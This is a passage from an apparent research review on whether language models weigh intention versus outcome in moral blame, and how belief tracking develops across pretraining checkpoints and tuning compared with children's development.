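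Anchor items are stories or statements with obvious answers. They can show whether a model's scale is usable before anyone interprets the main ratings, but they need to resemble the items being studied. The base Gemma gave an average of 5.48 to the statement that the doctor is a physician and 2.30 to the statement that he is a fish, nearly as wide a gap as the tuned model's. Someone who checked only these statements would have concluded that the base model's scale was usable. For Grace, better anchors would be other stories about plainly malicious and plainly innocent acts.

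The probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers reveal differences that don't show up in single answers. If a model gives "4" a probability of 0.8 and "5" a probability of 0.2 after one story, and 0.6 and 0.4 after another, its most likely answer is "4" both times, but its average ratings are 4.2 and 4.4. Wu and Shi used this method and also measured how much of the total probability fell on digits. In their preliminary check, this was 0.73 to 0.91 for the base model and 1.00 for the tuned one. Probabilities make small differences measurable, but they don't widen the range of a model's ratings, as the base Gemma's results show.

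A forced choice avoids the scale. The researcher presents the accident and the failed attempt together and asks which was worse, much as Piaget asked about John and Henry. This directly tests for the reversal that stretching a scale can't produce. But showing two stories together can change how each one looks, as it did for the children in Boston. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* also reports that models' moral answers vary with how the options are labelled and presented, so the researcher would have to present each pair in both orders and under several labels.

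Base models are also harder to test by forced choice because they have no chat format. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examined whether an incentive widens the gap between what a model judges right and what it would do. To treat the base and tuned models alike, the researchers gave both the scenarios as plain text to complete and read the probabilities of the option letters, with the options in eight different orders. The incentive widened the gap by 0.017 in the base model, compared with 0.030 in the tuned model when it was tested in its own chat format. The researchers don't treat the base figure as a validated comparison, because the plain-text format measures chat models inaccurately.

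Anyone comparing intent weights would also have to either test the tuned model in an unfamiliar format or test the two models in different formats. Testing the tuned model in both formats would at least show how much the format matters.

### What base models already contain

Base models make moral distinctions when given a suitable task. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gave seven base models and their tuned versions short phrases, such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", and measured whether the models were more likely to complete them with words like "justified" or words like "wrong". The phrases came in pairs that differed by one to three tokens (words or parts of words), which made one version better than the other by some standard.

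The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible for the preference. Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier words. The researchers copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measured how much the answer changed. The ten heads with the largest effect on moral phrases had just as large an effect on judgments of prudence, manners, taste and reasoning. Removing these ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios on a separate ethics test by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

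The heads' effects followed a similar pattern before and after tuning, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, which suggests that tuning mostly uses mechanisms for evaluation that formed during pretraining. The similarity may be somewhat exaggerated because the tuned models read the phrases without their chat format. Even so, the base models' preferences between good and bad acts make it more likely that the flat ratings in the Knobe study came from asking for a number.

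Cushman and colleagues suggest that a bad result affects moral judgment through its own process, and a finding by Liga and colleagues bears on this idea. When the phrases didn't end in "morally", the heads Liga and colleagues found mattered as much for phrases in which something good or bad merely happens to someone as for phrases about conduct. A bad event might therefore push a verdict toward "wrong" even if nobody meant any harm. The study didn't vary intention and result separately, so it can't show whether intention also has its own process.

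In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B and found more direct support for the idea that tuning teaches models to use information they already have. They wrote 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each in a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. A simple classifier reading the model's activations could tell the sympathetic version from the condemning one with 92% accuracy in the base model and 97% in the tuned model. But the base model's answer hardly depended on the version. On a logarithmic scale, sympathetic wording raised "Yes" relative to "No" by 0.04 in the base model and by 12.18 in the tuned model.

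Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning connects existing information to the judgment. If tuning did the same for information about a character's beliefs, it would produce the pattern in the table's second row. But the base model may have been unresponsive to the question. The 95% confidence interval for its shift was about 21 times narrower than the tuned model's, so its answers barely moved in either direction, even on individual dilemmas. Konrad and colleagues don't report whether the base model could sensibly answer any yes-or-no question about these stories.

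The dilemmas also do not separate intention from outcome. In one sympathetic version, the man who unleashes mass destruction explains why he sees no other way to save the people he loves. In the condemning version, a refugee boy describes the destruction as it reaches his home. A model could prefer the sympathetic version because it gives the man's reason or because it shows less suffering. Only a preference based on the man's reason would resemble the shift in children from judging outcomes to judging intentions.

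*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of seven models and found moral structure already present in the base versions. The effects of tuning were selective and differed between model families. The study also found base models easier to disrupt. Pushing the activations of the base Qwen2.5-7B in a chosen direction lowered its score on a general knowledge test by up to 5.2 percentage points, but changed the tuned version's score by at most 0.25 points. An experiment that alters both versions equally may therefore do more unintended harm to the base model's other abilities.

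### Is tuning a later stage?

No published study appears to have compared how a base model and its tuned version weigh intent and outcome in accident and attempt stories. Nie and colleagues compared two davinci models, but they used dilemmas. It is therefore unknown whether tuning moves models toward judging intentions or outcomes, and studies of related judgments give little reason to expect the same effect in all models.

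*Whose Norms?* (2026) tested models on conflicts between people's preferences and the norms of their culture. Instruction tuning made Llama and Qwen more likely to allow the preference, but DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm. The content of the tuning may also matter. Kasat and colleagues note that Qwen3-30B Coder, which was tuned for programming, used less moral vocabulary and scored lower on Kohlberg's stages than general-purpose models of comparable ability.

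Even a single stage of tuning can have mixed effects. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* compared four models before and after preference training. After training, the models were more inclined to save the larger group, which reflects a concern with outcomes, but the larger models generally gave more reasons based on duties and rules.

Tuning can also add biases that people don't share to the same degree. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 showed two biases that its base version lacked. Its advice favored harmful inaction over harmful action, and it tended to change depending on whether "yes" or "no" meant acting. The second bias could look like a change in blame if every question had the form "Should Grace be punished?", so a fair test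 would reverse the wording of half the questions.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tried to separate the effects of pretraining, tuning and random variation between training runs on cognitive biases. They concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that tuning modifies them. This fits the evidence from the attention heads better than the claim by Raimondi and colleagues that tuning introduces the Knobe effect, although they also allow that base models may have a weak asymmetry that tuning amplifies.

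The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a large study by Binz and colleagues in which tuning made models worse at predicting what people do in experiments. This is some evidence against the idea of tuning as growing up, which also assumes that tuning makes models more like adults. Adding details such as a participant's age made practically no difference to the predictions, even for experiments in developmental psychology, so telling a model that a five-year-old is answering is unlikely to be a good substitute for an earlier stage of training.

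If a direct test found that tuning lowers the intent share, treating later training as later development would mean that the model's moral judgment develops in the opposite direction to a child's. A simpler explanation would be that the base model learned from adult-written text to consider intentions, and that training against harm then partly overrode this tendency.

The comparison can test the developmental reading only if its defenders say in advance at which stage of training the share of judgments based on intention should fall and when it should recover. Without that prediction, they could count a rise as development and also explain a fall by appealing to the U-shaped course that Margoni and Surian describe, in which infants respond to intention and preschoolers later judge by outcome.

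Models with published copies from each stage of tuning, such as OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, would allow such a test. If the rating for accidents rose only after preference training, the preference data would be the likely cause, and researchers could check whether it rewards answers that condemn harm regardless of intention. If the rating for attempts overtook the rating for accidents after instruction tuning but before preference training, rewards for forgiving answers couldn't explain the change, though the example answers might still have taught the model to forgive.

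## Measurements during training of what models learn first

Base models make some moral distinctions before tuning, which is a short final part of training. To find out when a model learned these distinctions, researchers have to test checkpoints from pretraining. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares research on finished models to anatomy and research on checkpoints to embryology.

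Studies of finished models sometimes use developmental terms too. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares successive versions in a model series to look for growth in theory of mind. But each version is a separate network, so a better score in a newer version doesn't mean that any one network improved. Checkpoints, in contrast, are saved from a single network as it trains.

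Checkpoints can also reveal a phase that later disappears. A network that judged mainly by outcome for the first tenth of its training and by intention after that could, once trained, look exactly like one that had judged by intention from the start.

### When belief tracking appears

Rivière and colleagues tested checkpoints of three OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pretraining used 4 to 5 trillion tokens for the OLMo 2 models but only about 300 billion for the Pythia models.

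The test has 192 passages, made from 12 stories like the one about David's wine. Each story has 16 versions. They vary whether David sees Marta move the wine, and whether the last sentence begins "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". They also vary which location the text mentions first and which it mentions last, so a model can't do well just by repeating the last one.

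All the Pythia models stayed at about chance, although the largest is nearly as big as the largest OLMo 2 model. The smallest OLMo 2 model also failed, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, toward the end of the first and longest stage of pretraining. Their improvement during training is better evidence about the effect of more training than the contrast with Pythia, which is weak evidence because the two families also differ in their data and design.

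Late in its training, the 13-billion model suddenly got better at the "goes to get" passages in which David missed the move. At about the same time, it got worse at the "thinks" passages in which he watched the move. Both changes mean the model chose the original location more often, so part of the gain could come from a general preference for that location.

The timing is also imprecise because Rivière and colleagues spaced their checkpoints logarithmically. This leaves wide gaps late in training, so a change that looks sudden may have taken a long time. Developers also usually make smaller parameter adjustments toward the end of a run, which may have contributed to the late improvement.

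In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested the same passages on four OLMo 2 models, including one with 32 billion parameters, at 50 evenly spaced checkpoints each. They searched OLMo 2's training data and concluded that it didn't contain the passages. The table shows the percentage of passages for which each model chose the original location at the end of pretraining, calculated from their accuracy scores. A model that tracks David's belief should choose the original location when he missed the move and not when he watched it.

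| Parameters | "Goes to get": missed | "Goes to get": watched | Difference | "Thinks": missed | "Thinks": watched | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 23 | 2 | 29 | 25 | 4 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 0 | 4 | 56 | 31 | 25 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 10 | 44 | 94 | 81 | 13 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 25 | 58 | 98 | 65 | 33 |

The two largest models do respond to what David saw, but accuracy on false-belief passages alone would misjudge how much. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model correctly chose the original location 94% of the time when David had missed the move, but it also chose it 81% of the time when he had watched, a difference of only 13 points. With "goes to get", it was right only 54% of the time when he had missed the move, but the difference between the two situations was 44 points.

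The 7-billion-parameter model passed 80% on a broad grammar test long before it did better than chance on the belief passages. The size of the gap is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. The paper says belief tracking took about 25 times longer, but its percentages of training (0.05% and 12.5%) imply 250 times, and its token counts (25 billion and at least 300 billion) imply at least 12. The belief scores also kept fluctuating afterwards, so the first checkpoint above chance doesn't reliably show when the model acquired the ability.

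### The effect of "thinks"

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the passages to 41 fully trained open-weight models from five families. In 14 models (34%), the answers depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models, versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%. The 613 people in an earlier experiment had scored 82.7%.

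A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher. The number of training tokens made no reliable difference once size was taken into account. The apparent conflict with the checkpoint results may arise because token counts among finished models differ mainly between families, which also differ in many other ways. Following one network from the start of its training avoids those differences, so it can reveal an effect of training that is hidden in this comparison.

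People also chose the original location more often when the sentence said "thinks", and the size of this effect was close to the middle of the range for models. But whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers more than any model's.

Trott and colleagues suggest that "John thinks the book is in the box" hints that the book may not be there, since a speaker who was sure it was there would more naturally say "John knows". A model could learn this pattern from how people use "thinks" and favour the location where the object isn't when the word appears, without working out what John saw.

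Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this explanation by altering activations in the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They calculated how the activations differed between "thinks" and "goes to get" passages, then added this difference while the model processed other stories. In the middle layers, adding it to "goes to get" passages raised accuracy when the character held a false belief and lowered it when the belief was true. Subtracting it from "thinks" passages raised accuracy when the belief was true. The word "thinks" therefore seems to push the model toward one answer whether or not that answer is right.

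In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' study of 17 models, larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. Young children usually find true beliefs easier. Adults also do slightly worse on these true-belief passages, but the difference is much smaller than in the models. A large model can therefore pass the standard false-belief task, as an older child does, but fail the true-belief version that a younger child finds easy.

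In Rivière and colleagues' study, tuning markedly improved the 13-billion-parameter model on false-belief passages with "goes to get", which lack the hint that "thinks" gives. Its accuracy on the "thinks" passages hardly changed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar but uncertain benefit across instruction-tuned models, whose odds of a correct answer on the "goes to get" passages were about 1.4 times what the rest of their results would predict, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.1. For models tuned for reasoning, the odds were only about a third of the prediction.

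### Plain facts and the second character

A reader has to know what happened in the story to follow David's belief. Rivière and colleagues tested this more basic ability with 768 passages that asked where the object was at the start or end, who put it in its original place, or who moved it. The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to answer questions about the object's location and who moved it before it learned to track beliefs. It also answered these questions more accurately. One would expect this order if tracking beliefs depends on knowing the facts.

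Throughout pretraining, however, the model tended to name Marta when asked who had first put the wine in the garage, although it was David. Rewording the questions for the final checkpoint didn't remove the error. A reader would normally work out that David expects the wine to be in the garage from the fact that he put it there. The model may instead have learned a shortcut, such as choosing the original location whenever someone is absent, or it may represent who put the wine there but not use that information when answering the question.

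The model also got Marta's beliefs wrong. She moves the wine herself, so she always knows it is in the fridge. But when the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the garage, and it did so more strongly when David did not know about the move. The only other model to make this error was the smallest Pythia, with 14 million parameters.

Confusing what different characters believe could lead a model to misjudge who is to blame. Suppose someone secretly replaces the sugar with poison, and Grace, who doesn't know, puts it in her friend's coffee. A model that attributed Grace's ignorance to the person who made the switch could excuse that person instead of Grace. A study of blame during training should therefore ask the model what each character believes.

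### Moral distinctions during training

No published study appears to have measured judgments of accidental and attempted harm at successive training checkpoints. The closest work, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), covers 37 early checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. It uses probes, simple classifiers that try to use the model's activations to distinguish two kinds of sentence.

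In one set of sentence pairs, the two sentences differed in a single morally loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In another set, the reader had to combine several words, as in lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. The probes reached 70% accuracy on the loaded words by training step 1,000, on positive and negative wording by step 2,000, on the moral sentences that required combining words by step 5,000, and on grammar by step 6,000.

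This order resembles a developmental sequence, but it also matches how easily single words give away the answer. A classifier that used only which words appeared in each sentence, and nothing from the language model, scored 86%, 80%, 63% and 59% on the four sets. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the order could reflect this difference and relies on another test to show that the model combines words. At the end of pretraining, a probe trained on three types of moral sentence was right 85% of the time on a fourth type, compared with 60% for the word-only classifier.

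Some of the combined sentences are about motives and others are about consequences, but they don't separate intention from outcome. In a pair meant to vary the consequence, someone keeps a secret "to keep his sister safe" or "to keep his sister hurt", which changes what he wants as well as what happens to her. A probe also can't show that the model uses a distinction to judge anyone, only that the activations contain it.

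A companion paper, Reblitz-Richardson's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), examined six categories of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The model's activations distinguished the categories early in pretraining but showed no sign of the two broader groups that a leading psychological theory predicts. With only six categories, the test for these groups could not have reached statistical significance whatever the result.

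The probe could classify the combined moral sentences after about 10 billion tokens, while in the belief studies the same 1-billion-parameter model still barely tracked beliefs after 4 trillion. This doesn't show that models learn morality first, because telling a kind motive from a cruel one in a sentence requires much less than excusing someone who acted on a false belief. Studies of models have so far measured only the belief half of the childhood sequence.

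### How the same models could supply the missing half

The OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters are good candidates for the missing measurement, because the 1-billion-parameter model barely tracks beliefs. Researchers could test belief and blame at the same checkpoints, using new stories that each have the same four versions as Grace's. For each story, the model would predict what the character will do next and, in a separate prompt, judge what the character did.

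Researchers could test judgments of both wrongness and punishment with sentence completion, which suits base models. For wrongness, the text could end with "What Grace did was", and they would compare the probabilities of "wrong" and "fine". For punishment, it could end with "Grace should be", and they would compare "punished" and "forgiven". Plainly malicious and plainly innocent acts would again serve as anchor items, so that researchers don't mistake an early checkpoint's near-random answers for a focus on outcomes.

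In the stories, saying that Grace "thinks" the powder is sugar may itself hint that it isn't. It would be safer to write that Grace reads a label saying "sugar" on the container. The stories also should not contain words such as "accidentally", which can prompt forgiveness by themselves.

If models develop in the same order as children, they should first learn to distinguish what David saw from what he missed, and only later become more lenient about accidents caused by ignorance. Testing this in OLMo 2 would require many checkpoints from the second half of pretraining, because belief tracking appears late in that model.

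Open training data would help explain the result. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched OLMo 2 32B's training data for passages that matched the model's moral answers. The few matches came mostly from pretraining and were concentrated in the model's explanations, not its final decisions. A similar search could check whether stories about excusable accidents became more common shortly before the model's judgments changed.

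### Would the same order mean the same mechanism?

Chemla and Nefdt (2024) argue in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* that finding the childhood order in such a study wouldn't settle how models learn, because several kinds of learner can produce the same behaviour. They discuss a study by Evanson and colleagues in which language models acquired some grammatical constructions in the same order as children. That order may come from the training text, or from the design of the models, since developers have spent years selecting designs that do well on language tests.

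Selection is a bigger worry for final scores than for the order in which abilities appear. False-belief tasks are well known, so developers could have favoured designs that pass them. Nobody appears to have measured whether OLMo 2 learns to track beliefs before it learns to forgive accidents, so developers could not have selected for that order directly, though selection for general language ability could still have produced it. Chemla and Nefdt warn that if developers optimise models to follow a human sequence, finding that sequence will no longer be evidence that it arises naturally.

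Shah and Varma defend such comparisons differently. They argue that a model can help predict human behaviour if its pattern of performance matches people's, even if it works differently inside. They recommend checking the path of learning as well as the final result, and repeating the check with different tasks. On this view, if a model became more lenient about accidents after extra practice with false beliefs, that result would suggest a training experiment for children, whatever the model's mechanism.

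But a prediction of this kind depends on the match, which can fail outside the original test. The errors about Marta are one example. Chemla and Nefdt give a more extreme one, in which researchers found nonsense strings that prompt some models to name a country's capital more reliably than a plain English question does. A person who could answer the English question would not understand these strings.

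The order of learning could also come from the order of the training text. Pythia's developers trained every model size on the same text in the same order, so agreement between sizes can't rule this out. According to *Logic Before Language* (2026), earlier studies found that models acquire skills in broadly similar orders across random seeds, model families and mixtures of training data. That makes text order a less likely explanation for skills in general, but nobody has checked it for belief and blame.

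Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of nine models. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Tasks that combined several steps, such as adding "-ing" to a verb and then capitalising it, usually came after the individual steps. But the orders no longer matched closely when the researchers instead measured when each model reached a set fraction of its own best score on each task.

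The choice of threshold can make one ability seem to develop before another when both develop together. Suppose guessing gives 50% on both belief and blame questions, and a model eventually reaches 95% on belief and 75% on blame. Suppose also that at every point in training, both scores have made the same share of their total gain. With a threshold of 70%, belief tracking seems to come first, because the belief score passes 70% after 44% of its gain and the blame score only after 80%. Dating each ability by when its score reaches half of its total gain would give the same time for both.

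Accuracy also falls when a task requires several correct steps. If a model works out a character's belief correctly 80% of the time and, independently, applies the excuse correctly 80% of the time, it will get both right only 64% of the time. Its blame score will therefore reach any fixed threshold later than its belief score. In this case belief is a prerequisite for judging blame, but the same delay could appear if judging blame were a separate, harder ability.

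### Separating a prerequisite from difficulty

A better test would compare the two kinds of accident that Proft and Rakoczy used with children, those caused by clumsiness and those caused by a false belief, in stories that are otherwise as similar as possible. If belief tracking is a prerequisite, models should become lenient toward the mistaken person only after they can track beliefs, but they could become lenient toward the clumsy person earlier. If accident stories are simply hard to judge, both kinds of leniency should appear late.

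This comparison still depends on making the two kinds of story equally easy to follow. Researchers could check this by asking questions about plain facts and by including deliberate versions of both acts. They would also have to check whether the model is using a shortcut, such as excusing anyone who wasn't in the room.

Changing the training would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could take a checkpoint from before belief tracking appears and continue training three copies. One would get extra stories, with no moral content, about characters who hold false beliefs, another would get similar stories in which everyone knows the facts, and the third would get only ordinary text. If only the copy given the false-belief stories learned to excuse ignorance sooner, and the stories didn't change how it judged clumsiness, then belief tracking would have helped it learn to excuse ignorance.

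Liu and colleagues describe earlier research that defines one skill as supporting another if practising it reduces the data needed to learn the other. *Logic Before Language* uses a related method, training models on formal derivations before ordinary language. But a skill can help without being necessary. To test whether learning about beliefs is necessary, researchers would have to keep a model from learning about them, which is difficult because people mention beliefs in almost every kind of text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest leaving out the standard false-belief stories, but this would remove only one familiar format.

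Researchers can also intervene in the network by swapping activations, a method called activation patching that Raimondi and colleagues used to study the Knobe effect. In a story about a mistake, researchers could replace the activations that represent the character's ignorance with those from a version in which the character knows the truth. If the model's blame depends on its representation of the character's belief, its verdict should become harsher. The same replacement should make little difference in a story where the character simply trips.

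Such an experiment would need to avoid disrupting the attention heads that Liga and colleagues found. Models use these heads for evaluation in general, so disrupting them could change a verdict without affecting belief tracking. Patching also tests what a model uses at one moment, not what it needed in order to learn. Repeating the experiment at successive checkpoints would show when blame starts to depend on belief. If a model began excusing ignorance well before its verdicts responded to the replacement, it must first have learned to do so in some other way, such as from the wording of the stories.

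## Studies of whether belief tracking feeds into blame in models

Researchers can also look for a link between belief tracking and blame in finished models. They can compare models to see whether those with better false-belief scores have a higher intent share. They can compare stories within one model to see whether its blame for a character varies with the belief or intention it attributes to that character. Or they can change how a model represents a belief internally and see whether its blame changes.

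No published study appears to have measured false-belief accuracy and the intent share in the same models. None appears to have changed a model's representation of a false belief and measured the effect on how much the model blames someone for an accident. The available studies test parts of the link between belief tracking and blame, or similar links between other abilities.

### Comparing models

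Children who pass false-belief questions make more use of intention in their judgments. The same association across models could easily come from general ability. Scores on most tests rise with model size and amount of training, and Rivière and colleagues found that false-belief scores do too.

A partial correlation estimates how much of a link would remain among models of equal general ability. Suppose false-belief accuracy and intent share correlate at 0.7, and each correlates at 0.8 with general ability. General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The partial correlation is

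(0.7 − 0.64) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17.

The link between belief tracking and blame in models once looked strong but has almost disappeared. A study would need about 280 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting the weak link that remains.

The answer also depends on how well researchers measure general ability. Suppose the two abilities correlate at 0.64 only because of general ability, but the benchmark used to measure it is noisy and correlates at just 0.7 with each of them. The partial correlation would then be (0.64 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.29, when it should be zero. If the benchmark includes questions that require tracking beliefs, controlling for it can instead make the correlation too low, because it removes part of the link the study is looking for.

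Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, compared models' theory of mind with their pragmatics, the ability to work out from context what a speaker means. Across 48 models from seven families, average accuracy on the two correlated at 0.68. In an analysis that included model size and whether the model had been tuned, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did. So language ability probably doesn't explain the whole link, but general reasoning ability still might.

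Forty-eight models also provide less evidence than 48 people would, because models in the same family share much of their design and training data. If each of the seven families counted only once, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so 0.68 would not be significant. The effective number of models is somewhere between seven and 48.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the missing comparison. It tested 21 models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models judged whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, predicted what she would do next and, given that she paid for the can, judged whether that was reasonable. The correct answer to the last question depends on Mary's ignorance in much the same way as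 blame does, although calling an act unreasonable is not the same as blaming someone for it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| | Awareness | Next action | Reasonable or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 62.5 | 26.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
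| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

Across all 21 models, the published scores for awareness and reasonableness correlate at about −0.17, so the models that are better at recognising ignorance are, if anything, slightly worse at excusing it. But the smaller models that score about 50% on reasonableness are probably guessing, and this gives them higher scores than stronger models that systematically call Mary's choice unreasonable.

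The design may also lower the correlation. The main character is always unaware of the problem, so the right answer about awareness is always "no" and the right verdict is always "reasonable". A model biased toward negative answers will do well on awareness and badly on the verdict without tracking the character's beliefs. This may be how Llama-3.2-1B, with only about a billion parameters, reached 91.8% on awareness. Adding matched stories in which the character knows about the mould would reveal such a bias.

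Ceiling scores are another problem. Ten of the models scored above 95% on awareness, all within 3 points of each other, but their scores on reasonableness range from 9.6% to 65.8%. Most of the variation in these models' verdicts must therefore come from something other than the ability to recognise ignorance. A study of blame would have the same problem unless it used harder belief questions or included weaker models that can still follow the stories.

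If belief tracking is a prerequisite for excusing ignorance, no model that fails to track false beliefs should reliably excuse people who act on them. One clear exception, in new stories without telltale words, would be strong evidence against the claim. A positive partial correlation would be less informative, because it could also arise if belief tracking and excusing ignorance were separate abilities that improve with the same kind of training text.

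### Comparing answers within one model

*SimpleToM* asks about belief and judgment in the same story, so its scores also limit how often a model can have got one right and the other wrong. GPT-4o was right about awareness in 95.6% of stories and about reasonableness in 15.3%. In at least 80% of stories, it must therefore have answered correctly that the character didn't know and still called the act unreasonable. It can have got awareness wrong and reasonableness right in at most 4.4%. This pattern would be expected if recognising ignorance were necessary but far from sufficient for excusing the act, though a bias toward negative answers would also produce it.

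Gu and colleagues then tried to improve the verdicts of three models. In one condition, they put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking for the verdict. The share of correct verdicts rose from 24.9% to 84.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 15.3% to 42.2% for GPT-4o and from 10.0% to 25.8% for Llama-3.1-405B. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made almost no difference. Asking the models to think step by step helped somewhat, but all three stayed below 40%.

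Five-year-olds in Proft and Rakoczy's experiment also excused a mistaken character more readily after answering a question about her intention, though telling children in Paris to think about intentions had little effect by itself. Like these children, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the relevant information but uses it mainly when reminded of it. The other two models usually failed to use it even with a reminder. The reminder may have worked partly by suggesting which answer the researchers wanted.

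Some of the harsh verdicts may come from the way the question is asked. Paying for mouldy chips is a bad idea whatever Mary knows, so a model may be judging the purchase rather than her reasons for it. Adults did much the same when asked whether it was okay to give a friend a puppy. A question about blame would be less ambiguous.

### Intention and permissibility

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings of both intention and permissibility. Its benchmark, OffTheRails, has 400 versions of 50 dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote from templates. A hundred people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated 80 versions of ten dilemmas involving mild harm. In one, an architect called Noor renovates a park to improve its facilities, and residents temporarily lose access to it. The versions differ in whether the harm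 is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether Noor causes it or fails to prevent it.

The more people thought that the character intended the harm, the less permissible they considered the act. Both models showed the same relationship, but it was weaker, probably because the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating when asked about intention. Ratings that vary so little weaken any correlation, so the result doesn't show that the models gave intention less weight.

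The correlation also doesn't show that either model used its judgment of intention to judge permissibility. Both people and models rated avoidable harm as more intended and less permissible than unavoidable harm. A model could have learned separately that avoidable harm tends to be intended and that it tends to be wrong. Its ratings would then show the same correlation even if it ignored intention when judging permissibility.

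Asking about one story many times wouldn't solve the problem. If researchers ask the two questions in separate sessions, chance variation in one answer is unrelated to chance variation in the other, so the answers won't correlate even if the model uses the intention to reach its verdict. If researchers ask both in one session, the model may make its verdict consistent with the answer it has just given. This limits what any purely behavioural test can establish about a single model.

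Noor also knows exactly what the renovation will do, so OffTheRails can't show how models treat people who are mistaken.

### Responsibility, knowledge and fault

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) does vary knowledge. It tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, giving 19 configurations. In the main stories, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B has, for example, smoked or drunk heavily.

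On average, the models rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as the human average of 4.42. But in another set of stories, the models were much less willing than people to say that not getting the kidney was Patient B's own fault. So whether a model seems to judge as harshly as people depends on whether the question is about responsibility for an act or fault for its consequences.

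In that second set of stories, Patient B either knew about the health risks, didn't know but could easily have found out, or didn't know and couldn't easily have found out. People's ratings hardly changed across the three cases. The models rated the first two similarly but assigned far less responsibility and fault in the third.

The models' verdicts were similar in the first two cases even though Patient B is ignorant in the second, which suggests that the verdicts did not follow Patient B's beliefs alone. They seem to depend more on whether the ignorance was avoidable, which fits the negligence account of how people judge accidents better than a simple rule that ignorance excuses. In three further conditions, someone had wrongly told Patient B that the behaviour was safe, so Patient B had a false belief as well as a lack of knowledge. The models' ratings in these conditions were close to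 those for patients without access to the information.

The models also usually did not act on their ratings. Most people (67.6%) gave the kidney to Patient A, but models with extended reasoning did so only 9.4% of the time and the others 24.7%. Random allocation was by far the models' most common choice. Their written reasoning often included a statement that Patient B was responsible, followed by a fairness argument for disregarding this. A study that measured only punishment could miss an effect of belief, because a model that rarely penalises anyone has little room to become more lenient. Among the models without extended reasoning, the share of choices for Patient A still fell from 37.4% when Patient B knew the risks to 12.6% when Patient B had no access to the information.

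These results show that a stated lack of knowledge can strongly affect models' verdicts. They don't test whether models can infer that lack of knowledge, because the stories state it and the study didn't ask the models what Patient B believed. Patient B, unlike Grace, has also harmed no one else.

### Reported and internal readings

A model's answers about a character's mind may not reveal what it represents internally. Wu and Shi compared answers with internal representations in Gemma 4 12B, using their story about a doctor who discovers a colleague's fraud. They trained a probe for each of four motives on short texts that state why someone acted, then applied the probes to the model's activations just before it rated the doctor's motives. They put the probe readings and the ratings on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state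 its opposite.

When the doctor reported the fraud internally, the probe's reading for a wish to harm the colleague was 0.10 and the model's rating was −0.02, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's low ratings for malice seem to match what it represents. But its ratings were higher than the probe's readings for duty (1.18 versus 0.69) and concern for others (0.79 versus 0.05).

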